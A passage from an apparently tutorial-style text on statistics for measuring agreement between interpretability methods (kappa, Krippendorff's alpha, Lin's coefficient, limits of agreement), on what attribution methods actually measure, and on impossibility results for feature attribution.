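The methods make the same decision about 132 of the 144 heads, a raw agreement of 0.92. Nearly all of those 132 are heads that neither method selected, and two circuits of these sizes would score 0.83 even with no heads in common.

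Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects raw agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two methods selected heads independently, each at its own rate. Each method selects 1/12 of the heads, so pₑ is (1/12)² for heads both select plus (11/12)² for heads both leave out, or 0.85. Kappa is then 0.45. For two lists of equal length, kappa is algebraically the same as Kuncheva's index. The expected chance overlap is one head, so that index is (6 − 1)/(12 − 1), also 0.45. The Jaccard overlap is 6/18, or 0.33.

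A tiny p-value is a poor measure of how well two methods agree. A kappa of 0.45 is far above chance, since random selections would share six or more heads less than once in 10,000 tries, but each circuit still lacks half of the other's heads.

The same problem affects methods that sort things into categories. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes two observers who gave the same rating in 68% of cases, exactly the rate expected if their ratings were unrelated. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) calculate that when one of two labels applies 95% of the time, two raters should agree on 90.5% of cases by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is below chance. Two probes that each flag 5% of a model's answers as deceptive could likewise agree on 90% of the answers without flagging any of the same ones.

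Kappa has had critics for decades, mainly because it can be low when a category is rare, even if the raters almost always agree. Suppose two methods disagree on only 2 of the 144 heads, so that raw agreement is 0.99. Kappa is 0.97 if each method selects 72 heads and they share 71, but 0.49 if each selects 2 and they share 1. Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, sides with the critics, citing work from 1990 on situations where kappa is "unduly low" although the raters agree almost perfectly. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) calls this the paradox of Cohen's kappa.

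*Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* makes it look less like a paradox by showing that kappa can also be interpreted as an intraclass correlation, a type of reliability coefficient. Reliability depends on how much the things measured really differ, which is why the blood-pressure monitor was less reliable among athletes than among patients. A rare category also lowers reliability, because when nearly every head is outside the circuit, the heads vary little and a couple of mistakes can outweigh the real variation.

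That makes kappa too low only if agreement about the left-out heads matters. Gwet's alternative, AC1, calculates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average selection rate, so chance agreement is small when the category is rare. For the two circuits that share 6 of their 12 heads, AC1 is 0.90. For two circuits with no heads in common it would be 0.80, which seems absurdly high for a comparison of circuits. AC1 makes more sense when a "no" is itself a finding, for example when two screening methods both clear a model's answer and someone will rely on that result.

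Researchers can avoid most of the dispute by publishing the four counts, so that readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer. Researchers can also report agreement on selections (6 of 12, or 0.50) separately from agreement on omissions (126 of 132, or 0.95).

Kappa and Jaccard overlap also fall when one method selects more than the other. If one method returns 12 heads and another returns 40 that include all 12, kappa is 0.38 and the Jaccard overlap is 0.30. Both scores are lower than for the circuits that shared only half their heads. Checking for a size difference first helps avoid wrongly concluding that the methods found different mechanisms. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews the many other variants of kappa.

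### Rankings by several methods

Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation compare two rankings at a time. Six methods make 15 pairs, so a single figure for the whole group is helpful. Suppose three methods rank four features of a loan application.

| Feature | Method A | Method B | Method C | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Credit score | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Debt | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
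| Age | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Kendall's W measures how far apart the sums are. If the methods agree perfectly, one feature collects all the first places and another all the last places, so the sums are as spread out as they can be. If the methods contradict each other, the sums bunch together. The formula, for m methods and n features without ties, is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared distances between each rank sum and the average rank sum. The average here is 7.5, S is 35, and W is 420/540, or 0.78.

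W runs from 0 to 1, but random rankings give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.33 for three methods and 0.5 for two. W can therefore suggest too much agreement when there are only a few methods. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of methods avoids this problem because its expected value for random rankings is 0. It can be calculated from W as (mW − 1)/(m − 1), and is 0.67 for the three loan rankings.

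Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between values given to the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between values drawn at random from everything the methods produced. In his simplest example, two people give yes-or-no judgements on ten items and match on six. The observed disagreement is 0.40. Their 20 answers contain 14 zeros and 6 ones, so two answers drawn at random would differ 44% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.44, or about 0.10, which means that six matches out of ten is barely better than chance.

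Users of alpha choose how to count disagreement. For categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, disagreement is the squared difference between them, so one large difference counts more than several small ones with the same total. For ranks, it is the square of a distance that depends on how many ranks lie between the two values. Alpha for the three loan rankings is 0.69 and their average tau is 0.56, so a paper could report their agreement as 0.78, 0.69, 0.67 or 0.56, depending on the statistic.

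Alpha can also handle any number of methods and missing values, so it can be applied to methods like LIME that usually report only a few features. Most measures of stability don't suit these short ranked lists, because most apply only to sets of features and others only to complete rankings (Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell, 2020). But LIME's gaps aren't random, because it leaves out the features it ranks lowest. Treating them as missing therefore discards every case where LIME left out a feature that another method ranked first. It's safer to give the omitted features a tied last place.

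### Scores, and why correlation is not agreement

Suppose one method gives four features the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line, is 1, and so are Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau.

Many medical studies offered a correlation coefficient as an indicator of agreement. Bland and Altman (1986) wrote *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* to correct this mistake, saying of the coefficient, "It is no such thing." One of their examples is a physical case of the doubling problem. Calipers that pinch a fold of skin measure two thicknesses of fat. If one clinic records the reading and another records half of it, their results correlate perfectly, but their records are not interchangeable.

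Correlation also depends on what is in the sample. Bland and Altman measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large flow meter and a small one, and the correlation between the meters was 0.94. Among people below 500 litres per minute it was 0.88, and among those above it was 0.90. They point out that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agreed less well in each half of the group than in the whole. Similarly, adding a few hundred words that two attribution methods both score near zero can raise the correlation between the methods without changing how they score the words that matter.

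Lin's concordance coefficient is designed to fix the doubling problem. Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, measures how closely pairs of readings follow the 45-degree line through the origin, where the two readings are equal. The formula is

ρ_c = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

where s_xy is the covariance of the two sets of scores, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. In the doubling example, the covariance is 0.025, the variances are 0.0125 and 0.05, and the means differ by 0.25. The coefficient is 0.05/0.125, or 0.40.

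VSNi, which makes the statistics program Genstat, writes the same coefficient as Pearson's correlation multiplied by a penalty for bias. The penalty is 2/(v + 1/v + u²), where v is the ratio of the standard deviations and u is the difference between the means divided by the square root of the product of the standard deviations. Here v is 0.5 and u² is 2.5, so the penalty is 2/5. With equal means, the coefficient would have been 0.80, so most of the drop from 1 comes from the second method's higher mean, and the rest from its wider spread of scores.

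Software can give slightly different answers because Lin divided by the number of features when calculating variances, while some programs divide by one less. With only four features, this changes the coefficient from 0.40 to 0.46.

Intraclass correlation extends this approach to any number of methods. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between features, as opposed to differences between methods scoring the same feature. The basic version is

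ICC = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

where B is the mean square between features, W is the mean square within features, and m is the number of methods. (A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom.) For the doubling example, B is 0.075 and W is 0.0375, which gives 0.33.

The ICC has several other versions, which can give very different results. The basic version treats methods as interchangeable, as if a different pair might have scored each feature. If the same methods score every feature and the size of the scores matters, the appropriate version is two-way absolute agreement, which gives 0.47. The consistency version ignores any constant difference between methods and gives 0.80. If a paper reports an ICC of 0.80 without naming the version, the two methods' scores could still differ by a factor of two.

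Some versions describe a single rater and others the average of several. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, illustrate the gap with a dataset in which 13 people rated how similar pairs of words were. The reliability of one person's ratings was 0.59, but the reliability of the 13-person average was 0.95. The Spearman–Brown formula links the two figures:

ICC(k) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

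By this formula, six attribution methods with a single-method reliability of 0.30 would have an average with a reliability of 0.72. The higher figure fairly describes the averaged explanation, provided that the methods' errors are independent, but it would mislead someone who runs just one of the six.

### Limits of agreement

All of these coefficients hide the size of the disagreement. A concordance of 0.85 doesn't tell a loan officer whether two methods typically differ by half a percentage point or by ten. When two methods report in the same units, Bland and Altman recommend calculating the difference between them for each case and reporting the range that contains about 95% of the differences:

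limits of agreement = d̄ ± 1.96s

where d̄ is the mean difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences. For the two flow meters, the mean difference was only −2.1 litres per minute, but the standard deviation was 38.8. Rounding 1.96 up to 2, Bland and Altman got limits of −80 and 76, which they judged unacceptable for clinical use despite the correlation of 0.94. They contrast this with two ways of measuring blood oxygen, where the limits were −2.0 and 2.8 percentage points and doctors could safely use either.

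The people who will use the results should decide how wide the limits can be, ideally before seeing the data. The limits are only estimates. With 17 people, the 95% confidence interval for the lower limit ran from −114 to −45.

They also recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two readings, because a single pair of limits can mislead if the differences grow with the size of the reading. In the doubling example the differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which gives limits of about 0 and 0.5, but the plot would show that the points lie on a rising line. The usual remedy is to take logarithms, which turns differences into ratios and would show here that the second method's score is always exactly twice the first's. However, logarithms only work for positive numbers, and most attributions include negative scores and zeros.

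Few pairs of interpretability methods share units. SHAP and integrated gradients do if they explain the same output from the same baseline, because both divide the same change in the output among the features. Their scores therefore add up to the same total, and the differences between them add up to zero for every input. The mean difference across all features is then always zero, even if one method is biased relative to the other on individual features. Measuring that bias requires comparing the scores one feature at a time, across many inputs. For example, SHAP might give income 3 percentage points more than integrated gradients on average, and debt 3 points less.

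Using the factor of 1.96 also assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve. Attributions often contain many scores near zero and a few large ones, so it may be better to report the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

### What normalising removes

Researchers often rescale scores before comparing them, and with methods like SHAP and LIME they have little choice. But each way of rescaling removes one kind of disagreement from the comparison, sometimes the most important kind.

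Dividing each list by its total turns both lists in the doubling example into 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and concordance rises from 0.40 to 1. This is reasonable if the factor of two comes from a difference in units. But if both methods are meant to report percentage points of risk, the factor of two is a real disagreement, and the division removes it.

Standardising the scores goes further, giving each list a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lin's penalty for bias is then always 1, so the concordance coefficient equals Pearson's correlation and is no stricter a test of agreement.

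Rescaling each input separately also removes the difference between strong and weak explanations. Scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 become identical to scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, although in the first case none of the features made much difference to the output. For complete methods, dividing by the total can also produce enormous scores, because the total can be close to zero when large positive and negative scores cancel out.

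Taking absolute values discards the signs, so a method that scores a bankruptcy as +0.3 matches one that scores it as −0.3. Most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed counted opposite signs as a disagreement. Converting scores to ranks discards their magnitudes, so a tiny gap between two features counts as much as a huge one.

### Is Pearson better than rank correlation?

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) argue in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* that researchers had been measuring agreement between saliency methods with the wrong statistic. They recommend Pearson's correlation over Kendall's tau, which depends only on ranks. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, so reordering a few unimportant words barely changes it.

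Their example is the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other six words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06. The other method gives "great" 0.80 and ranks the other six words in the opposite order. Anyone would say these explanations agree, and Pearson's correlation is 0.99, but Kendall's tau is −0.43 because the two methods order 15 of the 21 pairs of words differently.

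This is a good argument against tau but a weaker one for Pearson, since the 0.99 comes almost entirely from one word. Without "great", the correlation is −1. That doesn't matter here because the other words are trivial, but a dominant word can also hide serious conflicts. Suppose two methods both score "great" at 1 in a seven-word sentence and five other words at 0, but one scores "not" at +0.3 and the other at −0.3. Pearson's correlation is still 0.84, although the methods disagree about whether the second most important word counts for or against the prediction.

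Jukić and colleagues also write that Pearson's correlation evaluates whether two methods give similar scores to the same words. This isn't quite right, because Pearson's correlation, like tau, is 1 in the doubling example, where every score differs by a factor of two. It would also be 1 if one method's scores were all 0.5 higher than the other's. Lin's coefficient comes closer to what they describe. It is 0.40 for the doubling example and 0.96 for the Rashomon sentence, so it reflects the difference in amounts without being too sensitive to the order of trivial words. But it only makes sense when the methods have the same units. When they don't, Pearson's correlation is a reasonable way to compare the overall pattern, as long as the researcher recalculates it without the highest-scoring word.

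Jukić and colleagues used the same two kinds of model as Neely and colleagues, a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, with four attribution methods and four datasets. Averaged over all pairs of methods on DistilBERT, tau was between 0.15 and 0.18, while Pearson's correlation was between 0.28 and 0.36. They take the consistently higher values as a sign that tau had been penalising minor differences. Part of the gap, however, arises because the two statistics use different scales. For scores that follow a bell curve, a Pearson correlation of 0.36 corresponds to a tau of about 0.23. Changing the statistic makes the disagreement on DistilBERT look milder, but even a correlation of 0.36 is low.

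The choice of statistic can change whether an intervention appears to work. Jukić and colleagues suspected that methods disagree partly because a model's internal representations of different words become too similar, so they retrained the models with penalties that discourage this. One penalty, called tying, keeps each word's representation close to its original embedding (the vector for the word as it enters the model). Tying raised agreement on every dataset according to both statistics. On DistilBERT, for example, the average Pearson correlation for short film reviews rose from 0.28 to 0.60, while the model's accuracy score fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

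The other penalty, called conicity, pushes the representations of words in a sentence away from their average, and its results were mixed. For the BiLSTM on a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, tau fell from 0.52 to 0.48 while Pearson's correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.70. On long film reviews, tau rose from 0.47 to 0.52 while Pearson's correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.64. A researcher who reported only one of these statistics would have drawn a misleading conclusion about where the penalty helped.

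They also found that methods agreed less on examples the model had learned easily (average Pearson correlations of 0.24 to 0.34) than on ambiguous ones (0.36 to 0.50). They suggest that easy examples contain so much evidence for the right answer that small changes to the input barely affect the prediction, which gives gradient-based methods little signal.

| Output | Statistic | Main trap |
|---|---|---|
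| Selected sets of equal size | Corrected overlap, which equals Cohen's kappa | Long lists overlap by chance |
| Selected sets of different sizes | Kappa and Jaccard overlap, with the four counts | Both fall when one set contains the other; Jaccard isn't corrected for chance |
| Two rankings | Kendall's tau or Spearman's correlation | The order of trivial features can dominate |
| Rankings by several methods | Krippendorff's alpha or Kendall's W | W averages 1/m for unrelated methods, not 0 |
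| Scores in different units | Pearson's correlation | One large score can decide the result, and amounts don't count |
| Scores in the same units | Lin's coefficient for two methods, intraclass correlation for more | Both depend on the range of scores, and versions of the ICC differ |
| Scores in the same units, with a known tolerance | Limits of agreement | Pooling features can hide bias |

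## Are the methods measuring the same thing?

Two methods can get a low agreement score without either being wrong if they measure different quantities, such as a patient's blood pressure lying down and standing up. Much of the disagreement between attribution methods seems to come from differences in what they measure.

### One box, five sets of scores

Suppose a model calculates the volume of a box with a square base. Its inputs are the height x₁ and the width x₂, so f(x) = x₁x₂². For a box 3 metres high and 1 metre wide, the output is 3 cubic metres. The table shows how several methods score the two inputs.

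| Method | Height | Width | What the scores mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 6 | Volume gained per extra metre, for tiny changes |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 6 | Volume gained per proportional increase, for tiny changes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 2 | Credit for growing the box from nothing while keeping its shape |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | Average credit when the height and width arrive one at a time |
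| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | Credit for growing the box from a flat sheet 1 metre wide |

The gradient consists of the two derivatives, x₂² and 2x₁x₂, which are 1 and 6 for this box. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 3 and 6, so a 1% increase in height adds about 0.03 cubic metres and a 1% increase in width adds about 0.06.

For integrated gradients from a zero baseline, the box is 3α high and α wide at a fraction α of the way along the route. The derivatives of volume with respect to height and width at that point are α² and 6α², which average ⅓ and 2 over the whole route. Multiplying these averages by the distances of 3 and 1 gives height a score of 1 and width a score of 2. Shapley values average each dimension's contribution over the two orders in which height and width can be added. A box with no height or no width has no volume, so whichever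 dimension is added last gets credit for all 3 cubic metres, and each dimension scores 1.5.

With a baseline of (0, 1), the two boxes being compared have the same width and differ only in height. Both methods therefore give height all the credit and width a score of 0, which doesn't mean that the model ignores width.

Depending on the method, width is six times as important as height, twice as important, equally important or irrelevant, and none of the calculations contains an error. Sarpong and Commey call this "disagreement without error" when working through a similar function.

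### The choices that fix the measurand

Five choices largely define what an attribution measures: the output, the grouping of features, the baseline, the path, and the method for filling in absent features.

Most classifiers calculate a raw score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities, and a method can explain either the scores or the probabilities. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "cat" and "dog", and fur in a photograph adds 2 to both scores. Fur then raises the "cat" score but doesn't change the probability of "cat", which depends only on the difference between the two scores.

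Grouping features differently can change the scores even when the model and the baseline stay the same. If the model of the box takes length and depth as separate inputs instead of a single width, the volume is zero until all three dimensions have been added. Shapley values from a zero baseline then give each dimension 1, so the score for height falls from 1.5 to 1 although the height hasn't changed. Integrated gradients also gives each dimension 1, so the two methods now agree exactly, although they disagreed when the same box had two inputs.

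Integrated gradients scores each feature relative to a baseline input, multiplying the feature's average gradient by its difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores zero, including the pixels of a black letter that the model has to recognize. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that switching from a zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of most features' scores.

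The path matters whenever features interact. Raising the height of the box first and the width second gives height a score of 0 and width a score of 3, because height adds no volume while the width is zero. The opposite order gives (3, 0), and the straight line gives (1, 2). The total is always 3 because it depends only on the two ends of the path, so you cannot tell which path someone used by checking that the scores add up.

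When inputs are correlated, SHAP's attributions also depend on how it fills in absent features. Suppose a loan model uses income in pounds and ignores a second column with the same income in dollars. An applicant's income raises the output 10 above the average. If SHAP replaces absent features with values from other applicants, regardless of the known features, the pounds column gets 10 and the dollars column gets 0. If it uses only values consistent with the known features, each column gets 5, because either one determines the other.

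According to Sarpong and Commey, one group of researchers recommends the first option for almost all uses because the second can credit a feature for its association with something the model uses. Another group prefers the second option, which uses values consistent with the known features, because the first tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as an applicant with two different incomes. The first option suits someone who wants to know which columns the model uses, and the second suits someone who wants to know which columns are informative about its output.

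### How much do baselines explain?

Koenen and Wright tested the effect of these choices on data they generated from their own formulas, so they knew how much each input contributed. In one formula, an input with an average of 2 was added to the outcome. For a network that has learned this perfectly, gradient × input gives the input an average score of 2, because it measures the contribution relative to zero. Integrated gradients gives an average of 0 if the baseline is the average input. The gradient is always 1, because each extra unit of the input adds 1 to the outcome.

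In their main simulations, they trained 200 networks on twelve inputs and correlated each method's scores for an input with the input's true contributions across 1,000 test cases. Methods based on Shapley values did consistently well. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also did consistently well when the baseline was the average input. For continuous inputs, the correlations for gradient saliency and SmoothGrad varied widely around zero.

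Those two methods did much better when Koenen and Wright changed the task to picking out the 10 of 20 inputs that affected the outcome at all. For linear effects, the methods separated relevant from irrelevant inputs almost perfectly, even with little training data. A gradient can therefore be good for detecting whether the network uses an input, even though it is a poor measure of how much that input contributed in a particular case.

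When Koenen and Wright shifted each continuous input so that its average was zero, a zero baseline and an average baseline became identical. Most methods then produced similar patterns of scores. The exceptions were the plain gradient methods and a version of LRP that weights positive and negative relevance differently. They concluded that different baselines are the main cause of the disagreement.

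That conclusion is convincing for their simulations but may not hold for models in general. In all their formulas, the inputs' effects added up. With additive effects, integrated gradients and Shapley values from the same baseline must give identical scores, because each input gets the change in its own term whatever the path. The methods disagree about the box because its height and width multiply, and the simulations excluded such interactions. They also excluded correlated inputs, for which the treatment of absent features matters. Koenen and Wright acknowledge both limits, but they also report that on the COMPAS data, each feature's scores were highly correlated across all methods except the plain gradient ones, so the pattern isn't confined to artificial data.

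Baselines also can't explain why Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP gave nearly unrelated rankings on DistilBERT, since both methods estimate the same quantity. According to Sarpong and Commey, Deep-SHAP is exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline, but only a heuristic for more complex architectures. DistilBERT has attention layers, so at least one of the methods probably gave inaccurate estimates.

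### Checking whether two methods are comparable

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and group the features in the same way.
2. Compare their baselines and how they fill in absent features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with many more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ after passing these checks.

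The SHAP and LIME explanations for Patient 22 would fail at step 2, because SHAP compares this patient with the average patient and LIME doesn't. Under the protocol, their disagreement about chest pain is therefore not evidence of an error in either method.

The protocol should also include the path. For the box, integrated gradients and Shapley values have the same output, features and baseline, and neither has approximation error, so the protocol would count their different results as a substantive disagreement. Sarpong and Commey do include the path in a broader principle. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of representing absent features and a way of altering inputs. Otherwise, they argue, the disagreement reflects those choices rather than the model.

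A difference between two measurands can be informative in itself. When a patient's blood pressure drops sharply on standing up, both readings are correct and the difference is a medical finding. Similarly, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a shared baseline always agree on an additive model, so a difference between their exact values proves that some of the features interact. A researcher who dismissed it as a difference in method would miss a fact about the model. To conclude that features interact, though, she would first need to rule out approximation error (step 3).

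### When LRP becomes gradient × input

Methods that are described very differently can also have the same measurand, as the basic LRP rule and gradient × input do in some ReLU networks. Suppose a ReLU unit has inputs of 2 and 1 with weights of 3 and −1. Its output is 6 − 1 = 5. The basic LRP rule divides this relevance of 5 in proportion to each input's contribution, so the inputs receive 6 and −1. Gradient × input multiplies each weight by its input and also gives 6 and −1. The two methods still agree across a whole network of such units, because each unit either passes its signal on unchanged or blocks it.

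Many units also add a constant, called a bias. With a bias of 5, the output above would be 10. If LRP counts the bias as another contributor, it assigns 5 to the bias and still assigns 6 and −1 to the inputs. But if LRP must distribute the full relevance of 10 among the inputs, they receive 12 and −2, which no longer matches gradient × input.

Sources state the conditions for the equivalence differently, probably because they treat biases differently. Koenen and Wright give the equivalence for ReLU networks in general. Sarpong and Commey require a ReLU network without biases and the same rule in every layer, with zero as the implied baseline. Their version of the rule adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the match becomes exact only as that constant approaches zero. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) set every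 bias in their network to zero and used gradient × input in place of LRP because it is simpler to compute.

In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients from a zero baseline also gives the same scores. Shrinking the input towards zero shrinks the signal to every unit by the same proportion, so no unit switches on or off and the gradient stays constant. Koenen and Wright add that the standard version of DeepLIFT gives these scores under the same conditions. The equivalence does not hold if LRP uses different rules in different layers, as it often does in practice, or if the network contains attention layers.

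### Probes, attributions and interventions

Probes and attributions differ in what they measure, not just in the choice of baseline or path. Suppose a loan model copies each applicant's postcode into an internal unit but uses neither in its decisions. A probe would recover the postcode with perfect accuracy. Integrated gradients would give the postcode a score of zero, and changing the unit would not alter any decision. All three results are correct, because the probe tests whether information is present, the attribution measures what the output depended on, and the intervention measures what changes the output.

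The opposite mismatch is also possible. An intervention can push a model's activations to values that no ordinary input produces. It might then change the output by moving activations in a direction where a probe would find no information, because activations don't normally vary in that direction.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) organise claims about a model's internals using the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy: association, intervention and counterfactual. They illustrate it with refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request, and jailbreaks, prompts that get round refusal.

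| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
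| Counterfactual | The model complied with this jailbreak. What change to its activations would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on this run | The same change works on other prompts |

Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Probes provide evidence of association. Joshi and colleagues think the features of a sparse autoencoder and researchers' descriptions of them do too, because a description that predicts when a feature activates doesn't establish what the feature causes. Research on circuits usually provides evidence from interventions. If a probe predicts refusal with 95% accuracy but adding the probe's direction to the activations barely changes how often the model refuses, the results conflict only if someone reads the probe's accuracy as evidence of a cause.

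With a frozen model, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with edited activations and see what that particular edit does. This isn't enough to establish a claim at the counterfactual level, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", because the edit may have changed something else along with the concept of harm.

Joshi and colleagues want every interpretability claim to name its estimand, a statistical term that means nearly the same as measurand. They also ask whether the evidence could identify the estimand, meaning rule out the alternatives. Their example is two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them will not tell them apart, but a magnet will. So even a precise question can lack a unique answer if the available tests cannot separate the candidates.

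### What attributions provably cannot answer

An attribution may not predict what would happen if a feature changed, though people often read it that way. For the box, integrated gradients from a zero baseline gave width a score of 2, but widening the box by 1 metre would raise its volume by 9, from 3 to 12. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of methods, such predictions can be no better than guessing.

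Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete (the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output) and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

The theorem also needs two assumptions about the setting:

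- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline puts some probability on nearby values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough. For whichever local behaviours the user wants to tell apart, it must include models that behave that way inside the range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks with ReLU units can meet this condition.

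The user then has two hypotheses about how the output behaves as the feature varies near its current value, such as rising and falling. She applies some test to the scores to decide between them. Sensitivity is the test's lowest probability of detecting a fall among all the models that fall, and specificity is its lowest probability of correctly reporting no fall among all the models that rise. The conclusion is that

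sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

for every possible test. A coin flip, which ignores the scores, already reaches 1.

To see how this happens, suppose two models predict a patient's improvement from the dose of a drug alone. In model A, improvement rises steadily from 0 points at 0 mg to 10 points at 100 mg, and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 0 points at 0 mg to 15 at 50 mg, drops back to 10 at 100 mg, and keeps falling. For a patient on 100 mg and a baseline of 0 mg, every complete method gives the dose a score of +10 in both models. But raising the dose above 100 mg would increase the predicted improvement in model A and reduce it in model B, so the score can't show whether a higher dose would help. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this example in their proof. Given any behaviour near the input and any score, they can construct a model that has both by adjusting how it behaves further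 away.

This result doesn't show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof of that. The theorem concerns whether an attribution can answer a question about the model's behaviour, not whether two attributions agree. In the models that the proof constructs, all complete and linear methods agree on the score of the feature in question, but that score reveals nothing about the model's local behaviour.

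The theorem also describes the worst case over all models in a set, and training may rarely produce models like the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies, one of which is a calculation for a very simple set of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. With the input at 1 and a suitable baseline, a complete and linear method's score has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time.

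Their other reply is an experiment on trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tables and three sets of images, and explained 20 examples per network. They tested whether each method could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its spread in either direction and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to chance on the images.

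The theorem doesn't apply to gradients because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough range around the input, a gradient can perfectly separate models whose output barely changes from models whose output changes at least twice as much. SHAP and integrated gradients can't do this even for tiny ranges, because their scores also depend on how the model behaves at the baseline.

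### Fixing the question

None of this makes questions about a model's behaviour unanswerable. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once someone has defined the question precisely, a direct test can answer it. To learn whether a feature affects the output, choose a range for the feature and the smallest change in output that matters, try random values in the range, and see whether the output ever changes by that much. If the output can never change faster than L per unit of the feature, n tries give a specificity of 1 and

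sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the width of the range and ε is the smallest change that matters. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows exponentially when features have to vary together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 tries for a sensitivity above 90%.

The cardiologist with Patient 22 could use this approach to find out which wrong entry would change the estimate most. She can change the type of chest pain to each of the other types, rerun the model each time, and do the same for exercise angina. The changes in estimated risk are in the same units, so she can compare them to answer her question without SHAP or LIME. She still has to make choices, such as whether to adjust other entries that usually go with a given type of chest pain. But these choices are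 about her question, and a cardiologist is better placed to make them than to choose a baseline.

Specifying the question therefore gives attributions a well-defined measurand again, much as specifying "seated and rested" does for blood pressure. However, that measurand may not be the one the user needs. For example, the Shapley value of dose relative to 0 mg is exactly defined in both drug models, but a doctor can't tell from it whether to raise the dose.

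### Several circuits for one behaviour

For circuits, stating the question may not be enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's own standards single out one explanation. They trained very small networks to compute logical functions, so that they could list every candidate explanation instead of searching for one. They also held the purpose of the explanation and the standards of success fixed, so a difference in purpose could not account for differences between explanations.

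Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies on one of their networks, which had two hidden layers of three units each. The network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Many different circuits met the requirement of zero error, meaning that each gave the same output as the full network on every input. For a given circuit, several ways of reading its units as logic gates were also consistent with the activations.

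The other strategy is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for it inside the network. XOR has several, such as "at least one is true, but not both" and "the first is true and the second isn't, or the reverse". To check for a match, researchers replace some activations with those from a different input and see whether the output changes as it would if the network were running that algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms. Both matched perfectly, and each matched in several places in the network.

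These results come from exhaustive searches of tiny networks. They show that an explanation can score perfectly on the usual tests without being the only one that does, but they don't show how often large models have rival explanations. A large model has far more possible circuits, but it also has to handle far more varied inputs, which could rule many of them out.

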